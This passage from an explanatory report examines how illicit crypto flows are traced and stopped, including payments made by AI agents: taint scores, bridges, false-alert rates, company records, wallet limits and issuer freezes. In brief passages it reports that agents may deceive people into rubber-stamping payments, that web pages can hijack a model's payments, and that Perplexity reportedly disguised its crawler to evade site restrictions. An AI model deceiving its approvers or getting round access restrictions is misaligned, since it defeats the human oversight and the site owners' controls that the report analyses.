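Aldasoro and colleagues work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, but their bulletin presents their own views. They propose that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and banks check the score of any crypto before turning it into ordinary money. A score near 100 would mean the crypto came mostly from wallets on an approved list, and a score near zero would mean it was tainted by wallets listed as criminal. Authorities would choose a threshold, and these firms would refuse anything below it.

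The score would attach to each piece of bitcoin, or to the wallet for stablecoins. A strict country could accept only coins that had passed exclusively through the wallets of identified people, while a permissive one could refuse only coins with a link to a known criminal address. Intermediate options include requiring that money has stayed in approved wallets for some time, or allowing larger withdrawals with a higher score. Countries with currency controls could also count breaches of those controls.

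The bulletin does not specify a formula, so it also leaves open which taint rule to use. The wallet in the example, before it sends anything, would score 60 under a proportional formula and zero under the strictest one. If two countries used these different formulas with the same threshold of 50, the owner could cash out in only one of them.

Aldasoro and colleagues hope the score would make people careful about whose coins they accept. Coins with a bad history might trade at a discount, so a seller would have a reason to check them first. A seller could still accept coins in good faith and learn months later that they were stolen, but Aldasoro and colleagues argue that this excuse becomes less persuasive once cheap checking services are widely available. That seems too optimistic, because *Ghost Clusters* found that the market leader missed a large part of at least one criminal service.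 A seller who paid for a check could therefore still end up with bad coins.

A check at the off-ramp also misses an agent that never cashes out. If the agent spends stolen stablecoins on a server, the exchange refuses them only later, when the hosting company tries to cash them out. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the score could travel with the coins, which would let the host refuse them at the point of sale. Software can look up a score more easily than a person can, so agents might follow such a rule better than people do. But one wrong label could cut an honest agent off from all its suppliers within minutes, and its principal might not find out until the agent stopped working.

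### Mixers, privacy coins, bridges and private deals

Criminals have several ways to interrupt a trace, and each removes a different part of the record.

| Method | What it removes | What investigators can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer | The link between a deposit and a withdrawal | Both ends, with times and often amounts |
| Privacy coin | Sender, recipient or amount, depending on the design | Purchases and sales of the coin at exchanges |
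| Bridge | A continuous trail on one ledger | A deposit on one blockchain and a payout on another |
| Private deal | The trade itself | At most, a transfer to or from the other party |

Mixers usually leave investigators with a pool of possible withdrawals. *Beyond the Blend*, a thesis from Delft, used data seized from BestMixer to test whether customers' behaviour before mixing helped predict their withdrawals. Its best model chose the right one of five withdrawal patterns 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The thesis aims only to narrow the search, and its predictions can help an investigator decide where to look first. But each pattern covers many addresses, so a prediction can't show that a particular withdrawal belongs to a particular thief.

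Thieves now seem to prefer moving stolen funds through bridges. Global Ledger (2026) counted over $2.01 billion moved this way in 2025, nearly half of all losses and more than three times the amount sent through mixers and privacy protocols. Transfers through bridges are easier to trace, because an analyst can often match a deposit with a payout of the same value moments later. Still, *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (2026) names the ease of moving assets between addresses and protocols as one reason that sanctions on addresses are hard to enforce.

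The Binance theft of October 2026 suggests how much stolen money investigators can trace when they try. Platforms froze about 43% of it, although it went through many blockchains. But much of the industry was watching that money. Someone who loses $5,000 to invoice fraud can't expect the same effort, even though the ledger records that theft just as fully.

Privacy coins are harder to trace because their ledgers hide transaction details. *Anonymity Technology in Virtual Assets* contrasts them with the most popular crypto-assets, whose anonymity has technical limits. Investigators can compare what someone paid for a privacy coin at one exchange with what someone received for it at another, but there are few good public figures on how often this works. A criminal group can also run its own ledger. FATF says the Cambodian group's freeze-proof stablecoin ran partly on a proprietary blockchain,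 which made tracing harder.

A private deal may leave only a partial trace on a blockchain, or none. If a broker takes stolen coins and hands over cash, the blockchain records the transfer of the coins but not the cash. If an exchange moves a balance between customers in its own books, the blockchain records nothing. An agent's owner could also sell the agent along with the key to its wallet. The coins would not move, and every later payment would appear to come from the same owner.

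### Whether a person or an agent used the key

In September 2026, prosecutors told a Manhattan jury that a Maryland cybersecurity consultant had stolen around $53 million in crypto by exploiting bugs in the decentralised exchange Uranium Finance. The defence replied that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. A blockchain signature proves only that somebody or something used the right key. If an AI agent used it, the investigator also needs to know who instructed the agent, and the ledger doesn't record that either.

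Counting agents is also hard, because one agent can use many wallets and many customers' agents can share one treasury. A report that "10,000 agents" made payments last month is probably based on a count of addresses.

Some developers consider this an advantage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a blockchain can ensure that nobody treats an agent's transactions differently from a person's. The survey also argues that a wallet makes an agent automated but not necessarily autonomous. If so, there is little reason to expect an agent's transactions to look distinctive on the ledger, because a simple script with a wallet is automated too. Marino and Juels nevertheless want researchers to adapt fraud-detection systems to recognise agents on blockchains.

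Such a system could look at the timing of payments, but payments at four in the morning suggest software without showing which kind. Fee settings can sometimes identify a person's wallet program, but in x402 they would identify the facilitator's. Varied amounts may be more promising, but Hodge's two tests for x402 relied on them and gave estimates more than twelve times apart. To find out which estimate was closer, somebody would need a list of wallets known to belong to agents and another of wallets known to belong to scripts and people.

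Researchers who study websites can create such a list themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) had several AI agents explore a site and make their own decisions, so it was clear which agent had produced which traffic. To tell the agents apart, it then compared the timing of their requests, technical details of their connections, and how they behaved in the browser. Distinguishing agents is harder than telling software from people, especially as the user's prompt changes what an agent does.

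A seller that accepts x402 could use these clues because the agent's web request arrives with the payment, but an analyst who has only the ledger could not. Agents can also disguise themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites the internet company Cloudflare's finding that the AI search company Perplexity got around websites' restrictions by changing the header that identifies its program, so that it looked like an ordinary user. Combining several kinds of clue should make such disguises less effective, since a header is much easier to change than a pattern of behaviour.

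### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that looks for something rare can be quite accurate and still be wrong most of the time. Take a million wallets, of which 0.5% are illicit. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the illicit wallets and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 illicit wallets.
- It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 innocent ones.
- Of its 24,400 alerts, 4,500 are right, or about 18%.

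If an analyst needs half an hour for each alert, the whole list takes 12,200 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Improving the detector to catch every illicit wallet, with the same number of false positives, would raise the share of correct alerts only to 20%. Cutting the original detector's false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 69%.

Running a second test on the flagged wallets would also improve the list. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 91% of the wallets flagged by both would be illicit. In practice, two tests that use the same ledger will often misclassify the same wallets. A second test that uses an exchange's customer file or a seller's web logs would be better because those records contain different information.

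Detecting criminal agents is much harder. Suppose one in 100 of the illicit wallets belonged to an agent, or 50 in the million. A detector with the same error rates would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 other wallets, so roughly one alert in 445 would be correct.

None of this undermines a trace like the one in the Bitcoin Fog case, where investigators began with a known criminal service and followed money to and from it. A match was much more likely to indicate a real connection than if they had screened a million strangers. But a match from a general screening tool should not, by itself, be enough to close someone's account.

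### Records that companies keep

Much of what the ledger leaves out may exist in company records.

| Company | What it may hold | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Listings, logins, devices, downloads, payouts | Where the buyer's money came from |
| Model provider | The agent's instructions, its replies and the tools it called, plus billing details | Whether the resulting payment went through |
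| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments and login addresses | Why the agent did what it did |
| Card network | Card or agent token, shop, amount and time | What the principal told the agent |
| Crypto exchange | A verified name, a bank account and withdrawal addresses | What happened after the coins left |

The model provider's records may matter most, because they can show whether a principal ordered a crime or only asked the agent to increase a balance. In court, that could distinguish the first of the four liability cases from the second.

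Getting those records takes time. Suppose a wallet that received stolen coins also paid a hosting company $60. An investigator could ask the host which customer made the payment and which server it was for. If that server had been connecting to a commercial language model, the investigator could then ask the model provider which account had used the server's internet address, and request its conversations. The provider might have a verified name for the account or only an email address. This takes at least two legal requests, possibly to companies in two countries, and either company may have deleted its data before the request arrives. If the agent ran an open-weight model on the rented server, no model provider would have records of the account or its conversations.

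The companies rarely combine these records themselves. They identify the same agent in different ways, such as by a wallet address, an account number, an internet address or a card token. Privacy law limits what they may share, and most of them have no anti-money-laundering duty that would give them a reason to try. Each company may also see only an ordinary customer, as the host does when it receives the $60 as rent.

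Signed mandates could make tracing easier, because AP2's hashes would let an investigator with a court order match the shop's record with the payment company's without guessing from times and amounts. A permanent database that joined everything in the table would be more powerful, but it would also reveal what millions of law-abiding people ask their agents to read and buy.

### How much illicit money is there?

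Tracing companies estimate that illicit crypto volume in 2025 was around $150 billion or more. They add up what flows into addresses they have labelled as criminal, so their totals depend on how many addresses they have labelled.

Estimates of crypto crime can rise sharply as analysts identify more of the services involved. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from Chainalysis, puts the total for 2024 at $40.9 billion. A year earlier, the company had reported $24.2 billion for 2023, but by the time of the new report it had raised that figure to $46.1 billion, largely because it had identified more sellers and laundering services, including ones that operated through Huione, a Cambodian group. Comparing $46.1 billion with $40.9 billion suggests that crypto crime fell by 11%, but Chainalysis warned that this drop was probably not real. Comparing the first counts for each year, $24.2 billion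 and $40.9 billion, suggests a rise of 69%.

Aldasoro and colleagues use $51.3 billion for 2024, about a quarter more than that first count. They consider even this a lower bound because it covers only known illicit addresses and excludes money laundered from crimes that don't themselves involve crypto, such as drug trafficking. They add that stablecoins made up about 63% of illicit transactions that year.

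The companies also have to decide what counts as illicit, and sanctions make that decision especially important. A company that counts all of the $100 billion or more that passed through Russia's rouble stablecoin in its first year will publish a much larger total than one that counts only payments for identifiable crimes. These totals don't measure criminal profits, because the same money can be counted more than once.

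None of these estimates separates out payments made by agents. A label may identify an address as belonging to a scam or a sanctioned exchange, but it doesn't show whether a person, a script or an agent signed the payments. Agents' payments are probably still too small to notice in the totals. All the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined came to $44.1 million, or about 0.03% of an illicit total of $150 billion. Even if all of them had been criminal, they would equal about one five-hundredth of the amount that Chainalysis added to its 2023 estimate a year later.

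## Controls that can stop a payment

Tracing usually shows where money went only after it has gone, but controls can stop an agent's payment earlier, at any of six points between the model's decision to pay and the exchange where the recipient tries to cash out.

| Control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Cost to honest users | Agents it never touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | A request that looks criminal | Before the payment | Refusals of legitimate work | Those using models without safety training |
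| Wallet limit | An amount, payee or frequency outside a fixed rule | Before the payment | Missed purchases | Those whose owners set no limit |
| Second signature | Every payment, or those above a set size | As fast as the person answers | Waiting, and the person's time | Those with the only key they need |
| Screening by a payment service | A listed name or address, or an odd pattern | Milliseconds, or longer if staff review it | False alarms | Those that submit their own transfers |
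| Issuer's freeze | A police request, sanctions listing, court order or the issuer's own analysis | Within an hour in the fastest cases | Locked funds, often with no deadline | Those that hold only bitcoin or ether |
| Refusal at the off-ramp | Suspect coins or an unidentified customer | Only when someone cashes out | Delays and questions | Those that spend crypto directly |

The model's refusal probably stops few laundering payments, because each step can look like an ordinary purchase. The other controls don't depend on the model's judgement.

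### Keeping the model away from the money

Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing agent payments into three layers. Suppose the research firm tells its agent to keep its shipping data current for less than $2,000 a month:

1. In the intent layer, the agent compares sellers and proposes paying one of them $150. A language model does this work, so it may choose differently tomorrow.
2. In the authorisation layer, ordinary code checks the proposal against the firm's mandate, its spending limits and the sanctions lists. The same proposal always gets the same answer under the same rules.
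3. In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out the approved instruction exactly as written.

If the second layer rejects a proposal, the agent can revise it and try again. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle, not as a description of how all payment systems work.

As with a smart-contract account, the rules hold even if a web page fools the model, but they stop only the payments they cover. An agent that can revise a rejected proposal may find a version that passes by chance, so the wallet should count rejections and stop accepting proposals after a few. If the model controls the key to a self-hosted wallet, there is no second layer of control unless the principal builds one.

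### Limits and second signatures

Davidovic and Tourpe describe programmable wallets that cap amounts, restrict payees and control how often an agent can pay. If the research firm sets limits of $200 a payment and $300 a day, a hijacker can take at most $300 a day, which gives the firm time to notice. The $200 limit alone would do little, since the hijacker could make ten payments. That limit would also stop the agent from buying a useful $250 dataset.

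A cap on payments might also have prevented Lobstar Wilde's loss. The agent meant to make a small gift but sent its whole balance. A cap set in dollars or as a share of the balance would have blocked that transfer. The wallet has to enforce the cap, because if the cap exists only in the agent's instructions, whatever causes the model to get the payment wrong may also cause it to misapply the cap.

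For larger payments, Marino and Juels suggest wallets that also need a signature from a person or a more trusted agent. In a typical arrangement, the agent, the principal and a backup each have a key, and the wallet pays only if two of them sign. The principal can then recover the money without the agent. A second agent is faster than a person, but if both agents run on the same model, the same trick may fool them both.

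A signature is also only as trustworthy as the system that produces it. The money stolen from Binance in October left with valid signatures, and *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes a compromise of the exchange's signing systems as the likely cause.

### Approving 2,000 payments a day

If an agent makes 2,000 one-cent payments a day and a person spends 15 seconds reviewing each one, the work takes more than eight hours. The payments total $20, much less than the reviewer's wages.

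The reviewer would also stop paying attention. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to start looking. No public measurements of this fatigue in agent payments appear to exist, but hospitals have a similar problem. A 2006 review of prescribing software found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but doing so repeatedly also teaches people to dismiss alerts that matter.

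Marino and Juels add that agents may deceive people into rubber-stamping payments. Davidovic and Tourpe support human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, but accept that it is not enough when many failures happen at once. They also note that waiting for approval can do harm, for example by leaving a company short of cash elsewhere or making a currency hedge less effective.

Human approval therefore works much better for a few large or unusual payments, such as the first payment to a new seller. The reviewer also needs to see the payment's dollar value and how much of the balance it would use. A request to "send 52 million tokens" might not have alarmed Lobstar Wilde's owner, but a request to "send everything, about $450,000" probably would have.

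A person could check a sample of the small payments afterwards. If one payment in 2,000 were bad, a random sample of 50 would include it only one time in 40. If a hijacker had made a tenth of the payments, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The principal might not recover the money already spent, but could stop the agent before it spent more.

### Screening in the middle of a theft

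Payment companies' automated systems can screen far more payments than people can. Davidovic and Tourpe cite Visa and Mastercard systems that score a payment's risk in milliseconds. A company that hosts wallets or relays x402 payments could run similar checks.

The Binance thieves benefited from a gap in such screening. They sold $325 million in USDT for about $285 million in ether in roughly 20 minutes, mostly to professional trading firms, according to a crypto research and regulation lab. TRM Labs argues that checking addresses in real time could have revealed that the coins were stolen. It is unclear whether the trading firms had a legal duty to refuse them.

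### How an issuer freezes a coin

A stablecoin's smart contract records how many coins each address holds. The contracts for USDT and USDC also contain a blacklist that the issuer controls, as Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, explains. When an agent tries to pay from its own wallet, the process is roughly this:

1. The agent signs a transfer and submits it to the blockchain.
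2. The contract checks whether the agent's address is on the blacklist.
3. If it is, the transfer fails and the coins stay where they are.
4. If it isn't, the contract reduces the agent's balance and increases the seller's.

The issuer freezes a wallet by adding its address to the blacklist. The agent keeps its key and can still send other tokens, but it cannot send the frozen coins, even to another of its own wallets. One update can cover several wallets. On 9 November 2026, Tether froze five addresses holding about 24 million USDT, all in the same Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

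Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue replacements to the victim. It has returned about $1.2 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news digest. Circle's contract has no equivalent function, according to the same digest.

The companies have also differed in what makes them act. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, says Tether responds to police requests, often before formal proceedings begin, and to US sanctions listings and its own blockchain analysis. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Circle until recently waited for a court order, which could arrive too late to matter. It also reports criticism that Tether is inconsistent, sometimes letting coins go and sometimes holding them indefinitely.

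### How much issuers freeze, and how quickly

Tether had frozen more than $7 billion by 12 November 2026, working with over 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, according to 채 (2026) in *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*. The total in April was $4.4 billion, according to yyctrader in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. The Binance theft accounts for more than half of the increase. Elliptic estimates that issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025, according to ForkLog.

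Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft from Binance, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. The two companies had frozen $2.38 billion by the end of the day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026).

Those timings start at the theft. The delay between a freeze request and the freeze itself doesn't appear to be public, even for this case. Weeks and Kharif write that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes, which fits the other timings only if the 30 minutes began after the theft.

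The delay was still expensive. The thieves turned $325 million into ether, and 채 reports that they also swapped about $234 million in USDT for the Tron blockchain's own token before Tether froze what was left in two wallets. If these were separate sums, as the different blockchains suggest, about $559 million in USDT escaped the freeze.

In Basis Desk's comparison, 44% of the Binance money was eventually frozen or seized, against about 3% after the Bybit theft in 2025. Faster freezes explain only part of the difference, because the Bybit thieves took mainly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. A smaller victim would also lose more time, because it may not notice until morning that its agent lost money overnight, and would then have to persuade somebody to ask for a freeze.

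### A stablecoin designed to resist freezing

The clearest case of criminals adapting to freezes involves a Cambodian conglomerate. It launched its own dollar stablecoin after an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. FATF says the group marketed the coin as immune to freezing and beyond the reach of ordinary regulators. FATF doesn't name the group, but the US order it cites concerns Huione.

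FATF sees the freeze as a direct cause of the new coin. The coin's marketing supports this, though issuing a stablecoin can also be profitable in itself. The frozen money was less than 1% of the $4 billion or more the group had laundered, so the threat of further freezes probably mattered more than the loss. FATF warns that exchanges and other regulated businesses may not be able to rely on issuers to freeze suspect coins.

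However, a freeze-resistant coin is useful only if other people accept it. TRM Labs examined 34 casinos in Sihanoukville, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, and found that 99.9% of the $1.07 billion in crypto they received between January and early September 2026 was USDT on Tron. Payments on a private blockchain might not appear in this count, but USDT remained popular despite the freezes. FATF also reports that terrorist groups increasingly prefer stablecoins to bitcoin, even though no issuer can freeze bitcoin.

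Displacement therefore seems partial, because money that nobody can freeze is often less convenient or more expensive to use. The Binance thieves gave up about 12% of the value when they sold their $325 million in USDT, although this was partly because they sold so much so quickly. An agent that kept its savings in ether would have a milder version of this problem, because nearly all x402 payments settle in USDC. It would have to buy freezable coins again before it could spend much through x402.

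Thieves who move stolen funds into assets that no issuer can freeze still usually need an off-ramp, a service that converts crypto into ordinary money. The Binance thieves were left with about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. TRM Labs' Ari Redbord said further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

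### Emergency stops in contracts

Ether has no issuer, but some networks that carry it have administrators. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member security council. Basis Desk reports that after the Binance theft, at least nine members approved an emergency change that let the council move 8,425 ether out of the thieves' address without their key. The council could not have done this on Ethereum itself.

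Marino and Juels want researchers to develop a similar stop for smart contracts that agents publish. The simplest version is a pause setting that a designated person can switch on and the contract checks before each action. Developers usually have to include it from the start, because nobody can add it to an unchangeable contract later. In the pyramid scheme example, a pause could stop new victims from paying in, and a well-designed one would still let existing victims withdraw.

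A pause function could stop an agent's fraudulent contract only if the agent had built it in. The tools that agents use to publish contracts could add one by default, but an agent that wrote its own code could leave it out.

Davidovic and Tourpe warn that an attacker might trigger an emergency stop to shut down a legitimate service. They recommend dividing control of the stop among several parties and trying milder measures before a complete shutdown. People may also be reluctant to hold the power to trigger a stop, because FATF treats the ability to change a contract's settings as a sign of control, which can bring anti-money-laundering duties.

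### When a freeze hits the wrong person

Daodu notes that issuers can blacklist an innocent person who received stolen coins in a private trade. The blacklist covers a whole address, so if a wallet contains 40 stolen coins and 60 clean ones, the freeze locks all 100. In practice, this applies the strictest tracing rule, even where a court would choose a more lenient one. If a company funds hundreds of customers' agents from one address, a single freeze would stop them all.

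Mistakes may become more common as issuers try to act sooner. In November, Tether, Tron and Chainalysis announced a task force to find criminal funds before victims report a crime. Tether's chief executive argued that waiting for reports is no longer enough because criminals use AI to move faster. But early detection relies more on statistical signs of crime. If an issuer froze every wallet that the detector in the earlier example flagged, it would lock 19,900 innocent wallets to catch 4,500 illicit ones.

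Nobody appears to publish a count of wrongful freezes. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether had charged a fee to return their money. Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, calls the system private justice with no judge or deadline, and objects that issuers earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in interest on frozen funds. That amount is plausible, since $2.4 billion invested at 4% a year would earn about $263,000 a day. The interest also gives issuers a financial reason to delay returning money.

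A reasonable compromise would let issuers freeze coins immediately but require them to release the coins unless a court confirmed the freeze within a few days. Something similar happened after the Binance theft, but more slowly. About three weeks later, Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reported that a court had ordered 18 companies to keep the stolen tokens locked until a hearing on 1 December. Binance can afford to go to court over billions of dollars, but a hobbyist whose agent has $300 in a frozen wallet would probably have to pay a lawyer more than that just to begin contesting the freeze.
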